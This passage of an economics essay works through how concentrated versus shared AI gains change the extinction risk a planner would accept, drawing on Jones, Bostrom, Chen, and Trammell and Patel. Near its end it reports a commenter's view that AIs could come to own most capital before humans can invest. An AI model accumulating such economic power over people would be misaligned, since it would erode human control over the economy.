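By the same rule, the equally distributed equivalent grows each year at the average growth rate minus γ/2 times that year's increase in σ². If AI raises growth to 10% and σ² rises by 0.08 a year, a planner with γ = 2 values the result like 2% growth that everyone shares, which is the growth rate Jones assumes without AI. Starting from perfect equality, ten years of such increases in σ² would bring the Gini to 0.47, which is high but not unheard of.

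### The limit when a few people gain everything

With bounded utility, adding to the winners' wealth stops helping quite early, because the ceiling of 7 at γ = 2 lets each winner gain at most 1. If a share s of the population gains without limit and nobody else's consumption changes, the average gain is s and the cutoff is

δ* = s / (6 + s).

If everyone's consumption becomes infinite (s = 1), the highest acceptable extinction risk is 14.3%. If only a tenth of the population gets infinite consumption, the cutoff is 1.64%, compared with 1.62% when the same tenth's consumption reached 91. For one person in a hundred, it is 0.17%. Infinite consumption for a tenth of people has the same equally distributed equivalent as an 11% rise in everyone's consumption.

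The 6 in the formula is the value of a year of life. Replacing it with v gives the general version, s / ((γ − 1)v + s). Jones's newer consumption figures put v at about 4.5, which would raise the cutoff to 2.2% when a tenth of people gain. If new goods available only to the rich doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the winners could gain 8 each, and the cutoff for a tenth would be 11.8%. With equal shares, it would be 57%. Concentrated gains would therefore still justify less risk than shared ones, but both cutoffs would be much higher.

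Losses to everyone else quickly cancel these gains. At γ = 2, someone whose consumption falls from 1 to c loses 1/c − 1 in utility. If a share s of the population gains without limit, the planner breaks even when everyone else's consumption falls by the same fraction s. A singularity that makes a tenth of the population infinitely rich is therefore not worth having, even with no risk of extinction, if everyone else's consumption falls by a tenth.

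Jones's own model assumes 2% annual growth without AI, which lowers the cutoff further. In the earlier calculation, welfare per person is 325 without AI and 350 with a singularity. If only a share s of people reach 350 and the rest stay at 325, average welfare is 325 + 25s and the cutoff is s / (13 + s). This gives Jones's 7.1% at s = 1 and 0.76% at s = 0.1. If AI instead raises growth to 10% a year and a tenth of the population takes all the growth above 2%, the cutoff is 0.69%, compared with 4.9% when everyone shares it.

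When γ is above 1, any one-consumer singularity cutoff can be adjusted for concentrated gains by converting it to odds, multiplying by the share of people who gain, and converting back. Jones's 7.1% cutoff is odds of 1 to 13, so if only a tenth of people gain, the odds fall to 1 to 130, or about 0.8%. The table shows the adjusted cutoffs for several values of γ, with the same 2% growth for everyone who doesn't gain from the singularity.

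| Curvature γ | Everyone gains | A tenth gain | A hundredth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 93.4% | 58.6% | 12.4% |
| 1.5 | 16.7% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.03% |

The same rule gives the smallest share of people who must gain to justify a given risk. At γ = 2, a planner who thinks the risk of extinction is 1% needs at least 13% of people to gain without limit before going ahead. At a risk of 5%, the share is 68%. These figures count only consumption. Life-extending medicine would lower them if it reached most people.

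### The nearest published work

There does not seem to be a published version of Jones's cutoff with many consumers, though the tools have existed for some time. In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), Jones and Klenow had already included inequality in a measure of a country's well-being, along with consumption, leisure and mortality. But modellers of AI risk still often start from identical people. For instance, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses identical households, all of whom own AI capacity, in its example of AI investment and economy-wide risk.

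The most similar model is one of share prices in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. It divides consumption between a household that trades listed shares and a group of AI owners, who also hold founders' stakes and other equity that the household cannot buy. In the main case, a burst of AI progress raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. In a more extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold and the household's consumption still halves, which resembles the last row of the two-group table. The household buys listed AI shares partly to insure against these losses, which drives up the shares' price.

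Chen also lets the household block AI altogether by giving up 1% of its consumption forever. In his numerical example, a burst of progress has a 70% chance of more than doubling the household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter, and the household still blocks AI. It would let development go ahead if it could buy shares in the private AI firms.

That striking result requires a curvature of 10, far above anything in Jones's tables. Chen also acknowledges that AI agents wrote most of the paper, and that his general proposition about the household's veto is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The model helps explain why people might resist AI because of their incomes, but it can't yield a cutoff for acceptable extinction risk like Jones's, because it has no constant ū and sets the utility of extinction to zero. On its scale, dying is therefore better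 than any life, however rich.

### Where the argument breaks down

With log utility, the argument fails if anyone's consumption becomes infinite. If a share s of people becomes x times richer, the acceptable odds are s · ln x / 6, which grow without limit as x does, however small s is. Infinite consumption for one person out of eight billion would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty, even if nobody else gained anything. Jones already finds that conclusion unappealing when everyone's consumption becomes infinite, and it is much worse when only one person's does. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar objection to adding up utilities in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much utility from every resource that maximizing the total would mean sacrificing everyone else to it.

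A defender of log utility can reply that nobody will consume an infinite amount, and that concentration matters a great deal for finite gains even with log utility. To match a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption, a tenth of the population would have to become ten billion times richer. If one person in a million took the entire tenfold rise in average consumption, each winner would be about nine million times richer, and the cutoff would be less than 0.0003%. Their gains would justify a 5% risk only if their consumption multiplied by a number with about 137,000 digits, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

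With log utility, concentrating a fixed gain in fewer and fewer hands sends the cutoff to zero, but making a fixed group of winners richer and richer sends it to 100%. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, so enriching a fixed group can no longer push the cutoff to 100%. When γ is close to 1, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters in practice. At γ = 1.01 a person would need 2^100 times today's consumption to get halfway to it, so no economy could reach the consumption behind the 58.6% in the table. At γ = 1.5, the curvature Growiec and Prettner prefer, the ceiling is low enough to matter. In the two-group economy, the cutoff is then 18.6% if everyone's consumption rises to 10 and 2.9% if a tenth of people take the whole gain. Infinite consumption for that tenth would raise it only to 3.2%.

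## The case that poorer people have the most to gain

The two-group economy gave everyone the same consumption before AI arrived, but real people start out unequal, and that can raise the acceptable risk. Jones remarks that poorer people would accept larger gambles. This is because v(c), the value of a year of life, rises as people get richer. At γ = 2, someone consuming half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone consuming one and a half times the average values it at 9.5 years.

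Under his stopping rule, each of them wants the AI to run until that value reaches the ratio of growth to risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, this happens for both when their consumption reaches 1.57 times today's average. They disagree only because they start at different distances from that level. In this illustrative calculation, the poorer person would run the AI for 11.5 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, while the richer person would stop within six months, at a risk of about 0.5%. If the risk is 2% a year, the average consumer would never switch the AI on, but the poorer person would still run it for more than five years.

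### Starting from unequal incomes

The one-time choice gives a simpler formula. Suppose that AI raises consumption without limit, and that without AI everyone stays where they are. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the ceiling is 7, so a person gains 1/c. Dividing that gain by 7 gives the largest extinction risk the person would accept:

δ* = 1 / (7c).

The average consumer would accept a 14.3% risk of extinction in exchange for AI's economic gains. Someone who consumes half the average would accept 28.6%, and someone who consumes one and a half times the average would accept 9.5%. The poorer person would accept more risk mostly because they have more to gain. They have a utility of 5 and could gain 2, while the richer person has a utility of 6.33 and could gain 0.67.

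The poorer person would accept a 16.7% risk of extinction just to reach today's average consumption and stay there, which is more than the richer person would accept for unlimited consumption. This is probably the best point in favour of the whole argument. Unlimited wealth looks nearly worthless in Jones's model because it is valued for an average American, who is already close to the upper limit on utility, but most people in the world are poorer than that.

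Now let half the population consume 0.5 and the other half 1.5, keeping the average at 1. Average utility today is 5.67, compared with 6 for the average consumer. If everyone's consumption grows without limit, the planner's cutoff is 19.0%. By Jensen's inequality, an unequal present is worth less than an equal one, as was true of the future earlier, so the planner has less to lose and more to gain. The planner acts like a single consumer at 0.75, the equally distributed equivalent of this starting point.

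The figures in the table are illustrative calculations that use Jones's calibration but change who receives the gain. The middle column uses his growth paths, so consumption grows 10% a year for the people who gain and 2% for everyone else.

| Who gains | Unlimited consumption, γ = 2 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Tenfold rise, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 19.0% | 6.6% | 28.2% |
| Poorer half only | 15.0% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
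| Richer half only | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| One average consumer | 14.3% | 4.9% | 27.7% |

At γ = 2, the average consumer's cutoff is too low when everyone gains and far too high when only the richer half does. The planner would accept slightly more risk to enrich the poorer half alone than the average consumer would accept to enrich everyone. If the richer half's consumption grows at 10% a year, the average consumer's cutoff of 4.9% is right when the poorer half's grows at only about 5%. If the poorer half's consumption grows more slowly than that, 4.9% is too high.

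Log utility removes most of this, because a tenfold rise adds the same 2.3 units of utility for anyone. It matters how many people gain but not which ones, although a tenfold rise for the richer half costs three times as much as one for the poorer half. Starting inequality raises the cutoff for a shared gain by only half a percentage point.

With γ = 2, wider inequality strengthens the argument. If starting consumption is lognormal with a Gini coefficient of 0.4, close to that of American incomes, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.58 of the mean and the cutoff for a singularity that everyone shares is about 25%. But the cutoff reaches 100% at one seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and below that level the model treats life as worse than death. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so his γ = 2 calibration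 can't be used to test his remark about the world's poorest people unless the value of life is recalibrated. Under log utility, someone at a fiftieth of American consumption would accept a 52% risk for a tenfold rise, and 65% to live like an average American.

A sceptic can reply that the poorer half doesn't need AI to get much of this gain. Sharing today's consumption equally would lift average utility from 5.67 to 6 with no risk to anyone, and the cutoff would then return to 14.3%. On this view, the planner accepts the extra risk only because society has failed to redistribute. That seems right, but people who are poor now can fairly ask a planner to start from the world they live in. The reply is a stronger objection to hopes for a shared singularity, because a society that hasn't shared what it already has may not share what AI brings. Jones's growth version depends on less, since the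 poor only have to keep their present share.

### Longer lives

All these gains come from consumption, and the utility from consumption has a ceiling. Extra years of life aren't limited this way, because each one adds a full year's utility. Jones says mortality gains and extinction risk are "in the same units". At γ = 2 and 10% growth, his cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29.0% if AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

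The small worked economy shows where this comes from. The planner's 2% discount rate included a 1% chance of dying each year. Halving that chance lowers the rate to 1.5%, and welfare per person with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, against 325 without AI. If AI halved the death rate and added nothing to growth, the cutoff would still be 25.8%. Adding a singularity raises it only to 30.4%. Curvature mattered a lot for consumption but matters little here. At γ = 3, the cutoff with 10% growth is still 26.5%.

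When AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the singularity cutoff. Cutting the pure discount rate to −0.45% raises it to 91%, whereas the same cut lowered it to 3.1% when death rates stayed the same. Halving the death rate reduces the total discount on future years from 0.55% to 0.05%, so an endless stream of good years is worth about eleven times as much. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. He also gives an example that avoids this, in which the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount. That planner would accept up to a 50% risk to double everyone's lifespan.

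Longer lives also narrow the disagreement between rich and poor. In the worked economy with 10% growth alone, a person who consumes half the average would accept a 10.0% risk of extinction, and a person who consumes one and a half times the average would accept 3.2%. If AI also halves mortality, they would accept 33% and 28%. These figures assume that the medicine reaches both people and that they would not get it without AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate 30 years later anyway, the highest risk the average consumer would accept falls from 29% to about 15%.

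### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. The paper surprised many of his readers, because Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious academic subject. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves a great deal.

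The paper counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom puts their average remaining life at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live for 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

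Bostrom's threshold of 97% is higher than Jones's 29% for two reasons. Bostrom's AI cuts the death rate 35-fold, while Jones's halves it, and Bostrom's simplest model doesn't discount later years. His fuller models do, usually at 3% a year. In an illustrative calculation, adding only a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. With that discounting, the figure of 1,400 years hardly matters, since even immortality would raise the threshold only to 45%. When a reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that 1,400 was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it as an illustration and made the same point about his later models.

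Most of the paper asks when to launch, because safety research can lower the risk while people wait. Waiting costs lives, since some people die of ordinary causes before the launch. If research cuts the risk at a steady rate, Bostrom's assumptions imply a simple rule. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (ρ + m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, ρ the discount rate and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With 40 years left, a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 15%. People would wait 2.6 years if the risk started at 20%, and 11.3 years if it started at 50%.

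### Why the old, ill and poor should want it sooner

Bostrom begins his section on distribution by noting that the best time to launch differs between people. Someone old or seriously ill has little time to wait for a safer launch. Someone whose life is poor and miserable loses less if the launch goes wrong and gains more if it goes well. The table applies the rule to different people and adds a term for how much better life becomes. It keeps the 3% discount rate and the 10% yearly fall in risk. The first two rows reproduce Bostrom's delays, and the others are illustrative.

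| Years left without AI | Quality of life after a successful launch | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Same | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 40 | Twice as good | 25% | None | 6.7 years |
| 40 | Ten times as good | 32% | None | 4.1 years |
| 20 | Same | 27% | None | 6.0 years |
| 60 | Same | 10% | 6.1 years | 14.8 years |

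Poverty is a reason to wait less before launching AI. But however much AI would improve their life, someone with 40 years left does better to wait for safety work if the risk of extinction is above 34%, because even a person with nothing to lose wants to live to see the good outcome. A short life expectancy is a stronger reason to hurry than poverty is.

Bostrom then considers a prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If the worse off tend to want an earlier launch, that planner should launch earlier than one who counts everybody equally. He makes this case in words, and a small calculation suggests the size of the effect. Suppose half the population has 20 years left to live and half has 60, and the risk starts at 50%. A planner who weights them equally waits about 9.7 years. Doubling the weight on the shorter-lived half cuts the wait to about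 8.3 years. The difference is modest, and uncertainty about how fast safety work reduces the risk could easily obscure it.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Their youth therefore doesn't give them more time to wait for AI. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, though the gap in average remaining years is much smaller.

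It is harder to decide who counts as badly off when people differ in age. Giving extra weight to people with few years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to people who have lived only a few years favours the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the second approach with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just for having lived less. Judging people by their total expected lifespan treats the two equally. In rich countries that measure still favours an earlier launch, because people now around 80 have the shortest total lifespans, while today's children can expect decades of medical progress. For poor countries, where many infants die, he leaves the answer open.

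Bostrom gives most attention to a view he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little. A launch then puts the young at risk of losing a normal life and offers the old little beyond better health, so the best date moves significantly later. Bostrom answers that people undervalue years after 70 because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which successful AI would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that a 900th year would matter as much as a 40th, which the 97% figure depends on.

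In his later models, each extra year of life adds somewhat less value than the last. The curvature is 0.26, a figure from health economics research that is much lower than the 2 Jones uses for consumption. If life after AI is twice as good and the risk starts at 20%, this change moves the best launch from immediately to 1.1 years later.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations. Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, but his critical essay *Full speed ahead!* calls the paper's single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He suspects that Bostrom can recommend haste and then disown the recommendation by saying he was merely exploring one moral view. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things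 considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

One reader re-ran Bostrom's basic model, without discounting, to test how much its results depend on people being purely self-interested. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people launch after eight months and can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Across all the combinations in Bostrom's basic table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years. This seems the most damaging result in the discussion, because it keeps nearly all of Bostrom's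 assumptions and adds a sacrifice that few parents would refuse.

Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum, objected that ordinary people want things that a count of good years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. He thought the surgery analogy ignored the patient's own wishes. Häggström guesses that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept to live to 1,000, and he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, but argues that concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. These concerns can cancel only among people already alive, and neither he nor Häggström offers survey evidence about what people would accept.

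Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest model then gives the same value to a 97% risk of killing everyone as to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that this model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it ignores distribution and the declining value of extra years. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that even a fair lottery would leave some people with far more life than others.

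The most important objection for poorer people is that they may not get the extra years. A commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live to 1,400. Average remaining life would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to roughly 0.001%. If one person in a hundred lived to 1,400 and nobody else gained anything, a 25% risk of killing everyone would still be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model, because a few very long lives add so much to the average. With a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 0.8%.

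Another commenter feared that if AI obeyed a powerful few, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude, which would be worse than exclusion. Neither Jones nor Bostrom includes a future worse than death in his calculations, and people with little power today would have the most reason to fear one. Bostrom notes that people in the leading AI country, or those who took part in a successful launch, might gain more than others. He leaves such questions outside his paper's scope, so his argument for haste on behalf of the poor assumes that they would be treated the same as everyone else.

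## Who would receive the income and the medicine

Bostrom's argument for haste assumes that poor people would share in the gains from AI, while the argument from concentrated gains assumes that most people would not. Both assumptions are guesses about future wages, who will own the machines, what governments will tax and how fast new medicine will spread, and neither comes from the utility function.

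Most people live mainly on wages, while a minority get much of their income from profits, interest and rent. Economists call the owners' part of national income the capital share and the workers' part the labour share. A rising capital share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. If output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 6%, workers' total pay stays the same. The two-group economy, in which a tenth of the population takes the whole gain, describes this case if the other nine-tenths own almost nothing and get no transfers.

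### Why machines might stop raising wages

Two centuries of machinery have not pushed the labour share anywhere near 6%. In rich countries, the capital share has stayed between about 20% and 40%. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the standard explanation. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the worker's time becomes more valuable.

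The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra machines needed extra workers and so accumulating capital lowered its returns, but probably right about the future. Once robots and software can produce a close substitute for everything people do, owners can keep accumulating capital without driving down their returns, and the capital share of income rises towards 100%.

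Concentrated ownership matters for income inequality only when the asset brings in a large share of national income. Two firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, which has almost no effect on inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Under full automation, capital would bring in a large share of national income, so its ownership would matter. Trammell and Patel add that absolute wages might still be very high, so their argument is about shares of income and leaves open whether workers would be richer or poorer than today.

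Evidence on who would receive the income from AI comes from earlier automation. In the textbook one-consumer model, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed long-run interest rate, so the whole productivity gain ends up in wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) replaces the single consumer with households that occasionally lose their fortunes and start again from nothing. Savers then supply more capital only if the return is higher. Automation raises demand for capital, so returns rise permanently and part of the gain goes to owners of capital instead of workers.

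In the model, the automation of routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2014 lowered incomes in the bottom half of the distribution by 5% to 10% and raised those of the top 0.1% by 55%. In the one-consumer version, every group gained between 10% and 18% from the same automation. Whether half the population gains or loses from the same change in technology therefore depends on the choice of model.

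The result is a limited guide to AI. Moll and colleagues assume that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share over those years, though they acknowledge other causes, such as rising profit margins. The automation they study also raised productivity by only about 2%. A technology that multiplied output could raise wages even if owners took a larger share of the total.

### Weak links

Jones has since worked on a reason why labour might keep a large share of income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest task limits output, however good machines become at the others. The people who do these slow tasks, which they call weak links, become scarce and well paid. On their preliminary numbers, making all of today's software infinitely productive would raise American GDP by about 1%. Doing the same for all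 cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise it by 18%.

The historical record fits this fairly well. By their estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but the capital share of private business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. They measured the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic" step. Jones makes a similar point about computers, which have spread everywhere while earning a smaller share of GDP because their prices fell so fast.

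If people always have to do some tasks, the capital share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive all of it. If machines learn every task, the capital share reaches 100% and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, where the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the capital share stays at about 37%. If AI continues historical patterns, these three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from data in the 2030s which one we are on.

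Labour does best in the futures where AI changes the economy least. In Jones and Tonetti's middle path, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In an illustrative calculation from the two-group economy's starting point, a planner at γ = 2 would accept a 1.9% risk of extinction for a 13% gain shared by everyone. That is close to the 1.6% the planner would accept for a tenfold gain that goes to a tenth of the population, so slow growth with healthy wages justifies about the same small risk as explosive growth for a few owners.

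Workers could do better in the same model. If people remained necessary for 5% of tasks and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold and workers would eventually receive all of it. If they shared it equally, the gain would justify a 10.8% risk of extinction.

Several AI optimists reject the weak-links argument. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he discusses. He thinks that after 2030 the remaining bottlenecks will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. He suggests that caring for dementia patients may stay a human job,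 but that building more robots doesn't depend on it. If he is right, scarcity would enrich the owners of power stations and do little for wages.

The historical evidence supports Jones and Tonetti, but it comes only from periods when machines could not do every job, so it leaves open what happens once they can. For that case, their own model gives the result Trammell and Patel describe. The one-consumer model is therefore least reliable for explosive growth, the case in which the gamble looks most attractive.

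### Who owns the capital

If wages stop mattering, who gains will depend on what people own. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone owned the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality as the capital share approached 100%. But people with little wealth mostly own houses, which don't help produce chips or robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock, even indirectly.

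Ordinary savers may find it even harder to invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in the latest figures Trammell and Patel give. Many AI companies have raised money privately from founders, early employees and large investors, although ordinary savers own a little of them through listed companies that hold stakes. There doesn't seem to be a full public breakdown of who owns the leading AI developers, so the best available guide is who owns listed shares.

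The table applies that pattern to the two-group economy, where everyone starts out consuming 1 and AI raises average consumption to 10. In the third column, people keep what they had and only the gain is divided according to share ownership. In the last column, wages fall to zero and all consumption is divided according to share ownership. The consumption figures are illustrative.

| Group of American households | Share of listed stock, 2023 | Consumption if the gain follows ownership | Consumption if everything does |
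|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% | 487 | 540 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 40 | 43 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 1.18 | 0.2 |

If people keep their old income, the cutoff is 6.3% at γ = 2 and 12.0% with log utility, compared with 1.6% and 7.0% in the two-group economy. The cutoffs are higher mainly because the middle 40% own enough to more than double their consumption. So the assumption that nine-tenths of people get nothing is probably too pessimistic for a country with widespread share ownership, at least as long as wages don't fall.

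If wages vanish, the planner refuses AI under either utility function, even with no risk of extinction. When average consumption rises tenfold, the poorest half would have a fifth of what they started with, and average consumption would have to rise 50-fold to return them to their starting level. A flat 10% levy on everyone's consumption, paid back in equal amounts, would change the last column's figures to those in the column beside it and restore the 6.3% cutoff.

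Ownership would probably change from what the table shows. Rich people save a larger share of their income and can make investments whose fixed costs are too high for small savers. Past fortunes eventually shrank partly because heirs spent them and new entrepreneurs overtook them. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, capital would do the work of entrepreneurs, and families could pass that capital down.

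Competition between AI companies could spread some of the gain through lower prices. In the simulation in Continuations' *Modeling The AGI Economy*, the poorest tenth loses purchasing power when two firms dominate and there is no redistribution, and does better when 30 firms compete. Inequality still grows with 30 firms because richer households save more. The evidence is weak, since the author built the model with Claude and warns that it may contain errors.

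### Buying insurance against AI

People who expect to lose from AI could buy AI shares, as the household in Chen's model does. If the burst of progress that cuts the household's consumption by a quarter has a 1% chance of arriving each year, Chen calculates that AI shares should cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. The household pays more for AI shares because their dividends grow fastest when its own consumption falls. If a fifth of these bursts killed everyone, the ratios would drop to 20.5 and 12.0, because dividends don't help a household that has died. High prices for AI shares might therefore partly reflect fear of losing out. They could equally reflect optimism about profits, and Chen admits that the model matches real share prices imperfectly.

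Buying listed shares only partly offsets the household's loss, so it may still prefer to block AI. That result depends heavily on the curvature of 10 in Chen's example. In an illustrative recalculation that keeps his other numbers, the household blocks AI only if its curvature is above about 9. At 4, the value he uses for share prices, it allows development.

The model can't be used to value extinction, but Chen's calculation about government transfers is useful here and simple enough to check by hand.

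Suppose total consumption is 100 and the household gets 70 of it. In Chen's extreme case, AI raises the total to 1,000 but cuts the household's share to 3.5%, which leaves it with 35, half of what it had. A 30% levy on the owners' 965 raises about 290. Chen assumes that larger levies waste a larger fraction of the money, and in his most wasteful case 27% of this levy is lost. The household still ends up with 246, about three and a half times its original consumption. The owners keep about 675, up from 30.

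Even if 88% of the levy went to waste, the household would be as well off as it was before AI. But when total consumption rises by only half, the same 30% levy leaves the household 5% above its starting point. Transfers therefore work best when AI is most productive, and Chen suggests that governments could design them in advance to start only if growth surges.

### What a levy does to the acceptable risk

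The same reasoning gives a cutoff in the two-group economy. Suppose the government takes a fixed share of the owners' gains and divides it equally among the other nine-tenths. The figures are illustrative.

| Levy on owners' gains | Everyone else's consumption | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2, if half the money is lost | Cutoff, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
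| 5% | 1.5 | 6.2% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| 20% | 3 | 10.4% | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| 90% (equal shares) | 10 | 13.0% | 12.1% | 27.7% |

The figures for everyone else's consumption assume that no money is wasted. A 5% levy costs each owner 4.5 of a gain of 90 and nearly quadruples the cutoff at γ = 2. A 20% levy raises the cutoff most of the remaining way to its level under equal shares, even though the owners still consume 73 each. With log utility, a small levy has less effect and further equalising has more, because the value of extra consumption falls more slowly as people consume more.

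The levy has to be believable when society decides whether to take the risk. If there is only an even chance that the government will impose the 20% levy, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 6.2%, the same as for a certain levy of 5%. A small levy that is already law could therefore be worth as much as a larger one that might never be imposed.

Owners may have little reason of their own to share, because the economy can grow without prosperous customers. A popular argument says otherwise, since someone has to buy what the machines make. Imas models this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* In his model, workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners 20%, so when the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, demand collapses and GDP nearly halves. Imas doubts this would happen, since owners would probably find new things to buy or invest in, and governments would step in before GDP shrank.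 He also warns that people's welfare can fall badly while GDP keeps rising. Sharing the gains would therefore have to be a political decision.

### Can governments tax the owners?

Full automation removes the familiar objection that high taxes discourage work, because people's work no longer limits production. Trammell and Patel also expect voters to accept taxes on inherited capital income more readily than taxes on wages, because people see that income as less deserved.

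Collecting the money is harder, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it after about eight years. At 100% a year, this takes at most one year. Trammell and Patel think automation would also make capital more mobile because robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby and could go wherever taxes were low, perhaps even to international waters or space.

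High taxes on capital would also slow growth by more than they do now, because saving would directly drive growth in an economy where machines build machines. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid that slowdown in the simplest version of such an economy. It would not stop ownership from concentrating, which worries Trammell and Patel for political reasons. But the cutoff depends on consumption, and people move abroad less readily than their capital does, so a consumption tax seems the more practical way to reach the figures in the table.

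The levy could also take the form of ownership. Imas suggests a sovereign wealth fund, like Alaska's, that would give every citizen a stake in capital's growing share of income. If the fund bought AI shares before they became valuable, the government wouldn't need to tax the gains later, but it would have to buy before it knew which companies would succeed.

All these schemes assume that voters keep some power over owners who no longer need them as workers. Trammell and Patel answer that AI may give more people the ability to do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses, so ordinary people could still demand a say. A commenter on their essay objected that a virus would be less of a threat to states that run on machines, and that if the threat did work, rulers would have a reason to keep the human population small and easy to control. The commenter also expected AIs to end up owning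 most capital, because they would understand new kinds of assets before people could invest in them, in which case there might be no rich human owners left to tax.

### Transfers across borders

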